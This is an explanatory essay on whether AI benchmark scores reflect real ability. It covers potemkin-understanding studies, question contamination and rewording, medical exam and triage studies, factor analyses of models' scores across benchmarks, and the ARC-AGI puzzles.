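Some researchers think benchmarks don't need to measure an ability. Moritz Hardt, whose argument Sühr and colleagues discuss, values benchmarks because they rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the image-recognition test ImageNet with new pictures, the models' scores changed but their order stayed much the same. A firm choosing between two models could use such a ranking without knowing what the benchmark measures. Sühr and colleagues agree that rankings are useful, but add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. This rules out using them to compare a model with a lawyer, and probably to compare many models from rival companies.

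Benchmark authors rarely do the checking. About half of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered some evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing, but it could be as slight as a suggestion that the design captured what users want. Other checks were less common:

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Compared the results with other benchmarks of something similar | 35% |
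| Compared the results with human performance | 32% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |

Comparing models' average scores with people's is only a first step towards testing invariance, and two-thirds of the articles did not make that comparison. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it may have missed better or worse practice inside companies.

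Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) still found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few benchmarks, if any, had been validated this way. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. One benchmark, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked the models more as reasoning tests did than as other bias tests did. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a new model.

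## What happens when a model that passes a test is asked to use the same knowledge?

A law student who can state the rules on breach of contract should also be able to find a breach in an actual contract. Researchers test whether language models can apply their knowledge in this way by keeping the subject of a test and changing the task. Models usually do worse on the new task, for various reasons. A model may have memorised the original questions, depend on their wording, or be able to explain a concept but not apply it. Sometimes the model has the right answer, but the person using it still gets the question wrong.

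An early case is GPT-4's 2023 bar exam result, which was estimated to be at the 90th percentile. That estimate compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martinez's reanalysis ranked GPT-4 much lower among people who had passed, especially on the written parts. Changing the comparison group affects only the ranking, but GPT-4's low rank on the written parts suggests a gap between answering questions about law and using it.

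### Defining a haiku and completing one

Mancoridis and colleagues, who introduced the idea of a keystone, also measured how often models pass one and then misapply the concept. They chose 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had three further tasks:

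- **Classifying:** decide whether something is an example of the concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training had ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled 40 Reddit posts for biases.
- **Generating:** write an example that meets extra conditions, for instance one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
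- **Editing:** change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is how often a model failed at these tasks with concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Classifying is a yes-or-no task, so a model that guesses gets half the answers right. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for this task so that guessing would score 1. They did not double the other two rates.

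These results show a gap between explaining a concept and using it. Memorisation may be part of the reason. The internet is full of definitions of the sunk cost fallacy, and a model could learn one without learning to recognise the fallacy.

The gap varied widely by subject. When the models had to generate examples, they failed about 16% of the time for psychological biases and 71% of the time for game theory, where two of the seven models failed every task. Many of the game theory tasks had awkward extra conditions, such as not repeating any number in the payoff table, and a model that understood the concept could still fail by breaking one. Each model had only nine of these game theory tasks, so the failure rates for individual models are rough.

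Asking a model to define a concept is a very short exam, and a longer one might have caught the models that didn't understand. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a longer exam, which a model passed only if it also classified several examples correctly, and then checked whether it classified ten more correctly. The longer exam was only modestly better than the definition alone at predicting this.

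### Models that mark their own work

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. Nine models each wrote examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then judged in a separate query which of their own texts were examples. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (0.22 on the doubled scale). GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, did so below 2% of the time.

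Their second procedure for measuring potemkins needs no human markers. It starts from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects:

1. The model answers an MMLU question correctly.
2. It writes five related questions and answers them.
3. It also writes a slightly wrong version of each answer.
4. In separate queries, it grades both versions.

A model that understands the subject should accept its real answers and reject the spoiled ones. The grades were wrong by this standard about 31% of the time, which gives a published rate of 0.62.

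Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because errors go uncounted when a model accepts its own wrong answer. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. In one example, Claude was asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

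The bound holds only if every such disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, but an ambiguous question or an arithmetic error would also produce one. The two procedures also probably don't measure the same thing, since o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples but had a rate of 0.66 in the second procedure, slightly worse than average.

### Would people do better?

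Mancoridis and colleagues judged that a person who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not give any of these tasks to people.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this. It argues that students also memorise definitions to pass exams, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. Its author guesses that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time, but regrets that nobody checked. The post also objects to the doubled scores, but it wrongly halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled.

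The lack of a human comparison matters most for the psychological biases, where the models misclassified about 35% of the examples. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, who judged, for example, whether a Reddit post about a secretive girlfriend showed "naive cynicism". Psychologists can reasonably disagree about that, and an outvoted psychologist would also have counted as wrong.

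*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally against holding models to standards that people would not meet. It notes that people in experiments may get instructions and practice trials that the models don't. The potemkin study shows that when the models it tested defined a concept correctly, this was weak evidence that they could use it. The study didn't compare the models with people, so it can't show how much weaker this evidence was than it would be for a student.

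The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates may not apply to current ones. A more recent test, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), found a similar gap that almost disappeared in the best model. It gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life and scored each response from 1 to 5 on how well the model understood the situation and, separately, how well it reasoned about what the situation allowed. All 15 models did worse at the reasoning, by 24% on average. The gap was 28–37% for the four weakest models and 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for reasoning.

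Stricter marking of the reasoning could produce a gap in every model, but it would not easily explain why the gap was more than five times as large in the weakest models as in the strongest. The gap between understanding a situation and working out what to do about it seems to shrink as models improve.

### The same questions in new words

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) ask whether models do well on MMLU because the questions were in their training data. They ran three experiments on six models that are no longer current, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

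Reddy M and Karmakar began by searching the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They called a question contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results along with the correct answer. They found that 13.8% were contaminated, including six of the nine in philosophy. Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model trained on it. They estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points, but they got this figure by multiplying the contamination rate by the accuracy and a fixed factor of 0.4. They did not compare the models' results on contaminated and clean questions.

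For the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions in two ways. One version was a plain paraphrase. The other described important things instead of naming them. For example, a question about the Louisiana Purchase might refer to the land the United States bought from France in 1803.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
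| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| **Average** | **61.5%** | **56.4%** | **54.5%** |

The results show that at least some models are sensitive to wording. The two with the highest original scores each lost about 14 points on the indirect questions. Memorisation may be one reason, but indirect questions are also harder for people, who first have to work out what the question is about. The paraphrases are a fairer test, and the average loss on them was 5.1 points. GPT-4o did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, perhaps because it had written them.

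Most of Qwen3's score did not depend on the exact wording of the questions. Its accuracy fell when they were reworded, but it still answered about 69% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of the study's numbers look unreliable. Reddy M and Karmakar report an average loss on indirect questions of 7.0 points when they break the results down by model and 11.5 when they break them down by subject, although both figures should describe the same answers. They report the largest losses in law and ethics, 19.8 points each, and say that this matches the contamination they found there. But the two subjects they used, professional law and moral scenarios, are not among the 15 most contaminated. The contamination figures they cite are for other subjects, such as accounting and philosophy.

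In the third experiment, the models had to fill in a word missing from a question or a wrong answer missing from its options. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. That figure is surely too high, because they compare the models with someone picking words at random, and anyone who knows English can guess many missing words from the rest of the sentence. A missing option can also be obvious, as when the other three are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, False". The models reproduced a missing wrong answer word for word about 14% of the time, which is better evidence of memorisation, though some of those answers would also be easy to guess.

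DeepSeek-R1 never filled in the exact missing word, while the other five models did so at least half the time. Reddy M and Karmakar think the model had stored the meaning of the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring software misread its answers, which would also explain why it did little better than guessing on the original questions.

*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) makes a memorised answer useless in another way, by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that remembers the original answer can't find it in the list and has to reject each of the other options. The change strongly affected the 16 models tested. People would probably find these questions harder too, because it is easier to recognise a right answer than to rule out all the wrong ones.

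### Medical questions without the pictures

Medicine has the most evidence on whether good exam results carry over, because researchers have tested models on exam questions, on written cases and with patients.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each question describes a patient and includes at least one image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The researchers removed the images and asked the questions again. These are the results for GPT-5, then one of the strongest models:

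| Questions | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

The JAMA result is not very surprising, because doctors who reviewed those questions found that most could be answered from the text. The 175 questions in the last row are a better test. Doctors agreed that these questions required the image, and the text contained no clues. Guessing among five options should give 20%, but GPT-5 got 37.7%.

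To find out how GPT-5 answered questions correctly without their images, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Its accuracy without the images fell to exactly 20%, so its marks above that level had come from the original sets of options. GPT-5 may have seen those sets in training, since many of the questions are online. It may also have learned how question writers choose wrong options to go with a right one, but a doctor could not use either ability on a patient.

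With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

GPT-5 had good reason to guess, because the models were instructed to reply only with an option. A student whose exam paper was missing a picture would guess as well. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is what we would want from a doctor who hasn't seen the X-ray. When the researchers replaced one of the wrong options with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose to 42.9%, so it was still guessing in many cases where it could have declined.

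In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though the researchers admit that the new images may have been harder to interpret. GPT-5 still chose the newly correct option about half the time, so it was using the pictures, but less reliably than its original score suggested.

Newer models did better than older ones even in these tests, and Gu and colleagues accept this as real progress. GPT-5 itself is now more than a year old.

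### A chatbot with the right answer and a user without it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The study appeared in 2026, but the researchers collected their data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now obsolete.

The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

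The chatbots did well at naming conditions when they received the whole scenario directly. Much of that success was lost once a person was involved:

| | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

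The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. It typically suggested about two conditions. Only a third of its suggestions were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

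People without a chatbot named relevant conditions more often than people with one, and chose the right course of action about equally often. This is mainly a joint failure of the person and the model. A good doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms and made sure the patient knew which possibility to worry about.

The models also had a weakness that users' behavior can't explain. Given the full scenario, Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time but chose the right course of action only 48.8% of the time. This is another gap between having knowledge and using it, though the scoring was strict, since an answer just one step away from what three doctors had agreed on counted as wrong.

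Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark that uses medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Across models and scenarios, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models.

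Simulating the participants with a second language model didn't predict how real people would do either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios.

### Medical tests of newer models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of how well it judges urgency. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, they used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared the chatbot's 960 responses with the judgement of three doctors. MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test* reports that it underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. Because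 the cases were already written, users could not have caused these mistakes by leaving out symptoms.

A replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes some of the measured failures to the format of the test. If that is right, those failures show sensitivity to how a question is asked, which would still matter because patients don't all ask in the same way.

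Other tests found that models were too cautious. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times per case. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. In an experiment described in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, researchers could raise accuracy by about four percentage points if they asked several times and took the least urgent answer. This works only if the models usually overstate urgency when they are wrong.

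Both findings could be true of the same chatbot, because mistakes at either end of an urgency scale can go in only one direction. If "emergency" is the highest rating, a chatbot that misjudges an emergency can only rate it too low, and one that misjudges a case that needs no doctor can only rate it too high.

HealthCapital also reports that GPT-5 was inconsistent in 42% of cases, giving both right and wrong advice in response to identical input. Neither memorisation nor wording can explain this, because the input didn't change. A single exam score would not show the inconsistency, because a model with a 50% chance of getting each question right has the same expected score as one that always gets the same half right. But nobody could predict which patients the first model would give wrong advice.

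The best result comes from a study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur and Li, 2026), which tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. Before an urgent care appointment in the United States, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, and it produced a list of possible diagnoses. When the researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after the visit, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Doctors watched the chats live and never had to stop one.

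AMIE took the patient's history itself, so patients did not have to know which symptoms mattered. That addresses one of the two problems in the Oxford study. The other was that people did not act on correct suggestions. The AMIE study could not show whether AMIE solves that problem, because the patients went on to see a doctor. The study also had no comparison group.

Doctors, unlike the participants in Oxford, seem to benefit from language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But a doctor with a model may be no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

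One reason is that doctors can't always tell when the model is wrong. Among the 46 doctors, those who had the right answer and received wrong advice kept their own answer about 65% of the time. They kept it 35% of the time when the advice cited a source that they thought supported it, and 92% of the time when it didn't.

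## Do language models have a general factor of their own?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on mental tests. In people, this pattern, called a positive manifold, lets an employer infer from a good exam mark that a candidate will probably do better than her rivals at other tasks too. If models also have a positive manifold, their exam results may be a better guide to their performance elsewhere than their failures in medicine and game theory suggest.

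Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from a public leaderboard. The tests covered history, health, law, mathematics and common-sense questions about what happens next in a scene. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

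Later studies found even stronger factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science, programming and reasoning over long documents. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for a set of leading models. In creative work, *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 82% of the variation across 83 models and six kinds of task.

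These factors make a score on one benchmark quite informative about another. In Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, the science benchmark GPQA Diamond had a loading of 0.94, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, had the lowest loading, 0.77. In the one-factor model, the two should therefore correlate at about 0.72. If scores follow bell curves, whichever of two language models scores higher on GPQA Diamond will also score higher on Humanity's Last Exam about 76% of the time.

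The tests themselves explain part of the difference from people. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions, and luck then has little effect on their scores. Among the six shortest tests in Ilić and Gignac's study, where luck matters more, the average correlation was 0.63. The study's tests were also rather alike, since none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But verbal tests correlate with each other at only 0.55–0.60 in people, so similarity is probably not the whole explanation.

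The lowest of the 66 correlations, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same benchmark. Both sets correlated more closely with American history than with each other. Spearman's correction for luck raises the 0.35 only to about 0.44. So the subject of a test isn't always a good guide to which other tests it will correlate with.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities underneath the general one, including reasoning and mathematics, but the data supported only one narrower ability, a mixture of reading and knowledge. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, which it called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language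 modelling. However, the study had only 29 models, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards. In *AGC-Bench*, the creativity factor remained after controlling for reasoning, which suggests that good models have more in common than reasoning.

### Krakauer's score matrix

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute investigated how the general factor changed as models developed. His study, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, works like this:

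1. He put published scores into a table, the score matrix, with a row for each of 39 models and a column for each of 14 benchmarks. More than half the cells were empty, because new benchmarks had not existed for old models and companies had stopped reporting old ones. For the main analysis he kept the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.
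2. He rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. He calculated the correlation between every pair of columns. All ten were positive.
4. He found the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component.

The formula for this sum is:

$$G_i = \sum_{j=1}^{5} v_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $v_j$ is the benchmark's weight. The five weights were almost equal, so $G$ is close to a plain average of the rescaled scores. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5. The first component accounted for 4.50 of this, or 90%.

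Krakauer then split the models into generations and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

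Krakauer argues that models became less alike. In 2023, companies were all building larger models and training them on more data, which improved all their abilities at once. Companies then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. This change is hard to see when the data are pooled. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90%, because the early models were so much worse than the late ones at everything.

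The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. To see what chance could produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores within each column, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more, and with four models this would happen more often. He calls the last generation's result provisional. His better evidence is the fall in the first component's share from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the two middle generations.

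Even that fall could be a ceiling effect. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together, and the benchmark can no longer correlate strongly with anything else. Some of these benchmarks were getting easy for the best models by 2024.

Krakauer also thinks that the general factor hides trade-offs. When he removed it from the scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. But most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. If you subtract a model's average from each of its five scores, the remainders add up to zero, so a model that scores above its average on one benchmark must score below it on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting, including those between competition mathematics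 and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming.

### A factor without a shared ability

If a language model were made of sealed compartments, one for each school subject, nothing it knew about history would help it with chemistry. Doubling the size of every compartment would still raise every score, so scores in history and chemistry would correlate almost perfectly across small and large models of this kind.

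Language models differ enormously in size, which developers measure by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters.

Release date has a similar effect, since newer models are better at nearly everything. It accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. After he subtracted the trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the factor.

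Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who gathers more of it will usually get more material on both law and medicine, and perhaps more leaked test questions in both. Developers also all know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. A company that works hard on ten of them will raise all ten scores, while one with less money may raise none.

Leaderboards create a further problem, because many of their entries are near-copies. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, point out that people often submit adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Suppose a leaderboard has 50 versions of one strong model and 50 of one weak one. Nearly every pair of tests will correlate strongly, but the leaderboard in effect compares only two models, and two points always lie on a straight line. To try to avoid this, Ilić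 and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing models with similar names.

The cause of the correlations matters for models, although an employer can ignore it in people. If models' scores rise together because developers prepare for the same famous benchmarks, the correlation may not extend to a task that no developer has thought about. If they rise together because larger models learn more from their data, the benefit should extend to whatever else the data cover.

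### Separating size from capability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. When he predicted each model's scores from its size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores, the average fell to 0.48.

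So size explains part of the correlation, but well under half. By Kearns's figures, the largest component accounted for about 62% of the variation before he controlled for size and about 49% after, a figure typical of people.

Kearns then built size into the model of ability. In an ordinary factor analysis, scores depend on capabilities and error, and nothing is said about where the capabilities come from. He added a second equation:

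$$x = L f + e, \qquad f = w \log n + \epsilon$$

- $x$ is the list of a model's scores on the tasks.
- $f$ is the list of its capabilities, and $L$ contains the loadings of each task on each capability.
- $n$ is the number of parameters, and $w$ is how strongly each capability depends on size.
- $e$ is what is specific to each task, including error. $\epsilon$ is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain.

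A model's size therefore doesn't fully determine its capabilities, which in turn don't fully determine its scores. Kearns also transformed the scores because they rise with size along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line.

His ordinary factor analysis of the original scores had found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. His new model gave three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. His own results don't support that, because he got almost the same three factors from the transformed scores without including size. The transformation seems to have split up the dominant factor. All three new factors also still correlate with size.

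A larger model might do better on every task because its size gives it a general ability. Controlling for size would then remove some of the ability the researcher is looking for. The sealed compartments and a real general ability would look the same in this analysis.

Kearns's test of prediction is more useful for the exam inference. He hid one of the 19 tasks and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He learned how those capabilities related to the hidden task from the 80% of models that did worst on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Averaged over all 19 tasks, the squared error was:

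| Prediction based on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.47 |
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |

The improvement over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. But both methods that used the other scores predicted far better than size alone. A model's benchmark scores therefore help predict how it will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken, beyond what its size predicts.

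All 19 tasks were short multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, which made the prediction easier. Even among these tasks, correlations depended heavily on how similar the tasks were. Two tasks that involve looking up details in a list correlated at 0.93, while judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is telling the truth correlated at only 0.11.

Hardy and colleagues reached a compatible result using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models. They compared six structures, and the one that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that what improves with model size on one benchmark can go with worse results on another. A good score is therefore strong evidence of how a model will do on similar benchmarks and of which of two models is better overall, but weaker evidence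 of how it will do on a different kind of task.

### Three models and two tests

None of these correlations shows that any model has a wide range. Suppose three models take two tests, both marked out of 100:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 2 |
| Medium model | 75 | 4 |
| Large model | 90 | 6 |

The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all of the variation, but the best model fails test B badly. This failure doesn't show up in the factor analysis because rescaling each test's scores, as Krakauer did, turns the large model's 90 and its 6 into the same number.

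We can even predict the failure from the correlation. Each extra 15 marks on test A go with 2 more on test B, so we would expect a model to get half marks on test B only if it scored 420 on test A, where the maximum is 100.

If all three models had scored zero on test B, the test would have dropped out of the analysis. So factor analysis can miss abilities that no model has, just as it misses those that all people have. One example is long-term memory storage, which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lacked.

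A law firm that gives test A to three models and picks the highest scorer has learned which model is best, but not whether any of them can do the job.

### How models did on basic cognitive tests

Besides their factor analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use to study basic mental abilities. Each test had a text version and a picture version. They also tested 9 to 11 young adults, which is enough for only a rough comparison.

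One test measures spatial working memory. The test-taker looks for tokens hidden in a set of boxes, opening one box at a time and trying not to reopen boxes that can't contain a token. A perfect score is 1. The models could see a complete record of their earlier moves, so the table gives the scores of people who could also see a complete record of their own.

| | Text, 8 boxes | Picture, 8 boxes | Picture, 12 boxes |
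|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | below 0.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to remember the state of the boxes, while models find it hard to use information they already have. This conclusion is too general, because most of the models did the easy version perfectly in text. The weaker models often chose boxes that didn't exist, which suggests they couldn't read the picture. GPT-5's score on the hard picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description.

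In the second test, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing cell. On a text version made of letters and symbols, people averaged 43% with eight options to choose from, and GPT-5 scored 54%. On the picture version, people scored 81% in an earlier study, while GPT-5 scored about 28% and Qwen3-VL, the best of the ten models, scored about 49%.

The models did best on card sorting. The test-taker has to match cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and notice from feedback when the rule has changed. Several models reached the human range, which is some evidence of adaptation, although the test is decades old and has few possible rules. When the weaker models failed on pictures, they had often found the right rule and then stopped following it.

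A model's overall score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, which is good support for using benchmarks to decide which model is stronger. But scores on the picture grids alone correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. This hints that the general factor doesn't extend to such puzzles, though with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

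The picture grids did correlate closely, at 0.87, with ARC-AGI 2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, across the six models that had taken both. Five of the six scored below 10% on ARC-AGI 2, and the sixth scored 31%. Much like the three invented models, these six real ones all did badly on the second test, even though their scores on the two tests rose together.

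## How do models with high exam scores do on unfamiliar tasks and paid work?

The 2025 models that did badly on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's grid puzzles, are out of date. GPT-6.2, from November 2026, scores 95.8% on it. The best models can now also complete a substantial share of the freelance jobs that nearly all models failed in 2025. Novel puzzles test adaptation fairly directly, and freelance jobs do the same for range.

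### Learning that ends with the conversation

Training sets a model's parameters, which normally stay fixed once the developer releases it. What a user tells the model goes into its context, the text it can use while answering. If you explain a new card game, the model can play by your rules for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation, it won't have the rules unless someone supplies them again or the product automatically adds a saved copy to its context, as some do.

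A trainee who works out on Monday how the office files its invoices still knows on Tuesday, and by the end of the year she files them without thinking. A model can look up the rule in saved notes, but notes are a poor substitute for skills that come from practice, because people who have such skills often can't write them down.

The tests of adaptation described here involve learning within one session. A model could get full marks on them and still score zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did in *A Definition of AGI*.

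### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve a grid puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI and about five minutes in the second, where several rules may apply one after another. It also introduces a third version made of small video games.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to try the controls, watch what changes and guess the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, even green for "go", so that knowledge from books and websites would be of little use.

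| Version | People | Early models | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% on average | 0% to single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | every game solved by at least 2 people | 0.1–0.5% | 100% |

The human results for the first version come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the average for the second version comes from eWeek. GPT-3's score of zero comes from a comment by Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). The early scores on the second version come from ARC Prize (2025), and GPT-6.2's scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

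The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games in version 3. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person would probably still fail some of the games.

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level that it completes, the score is:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

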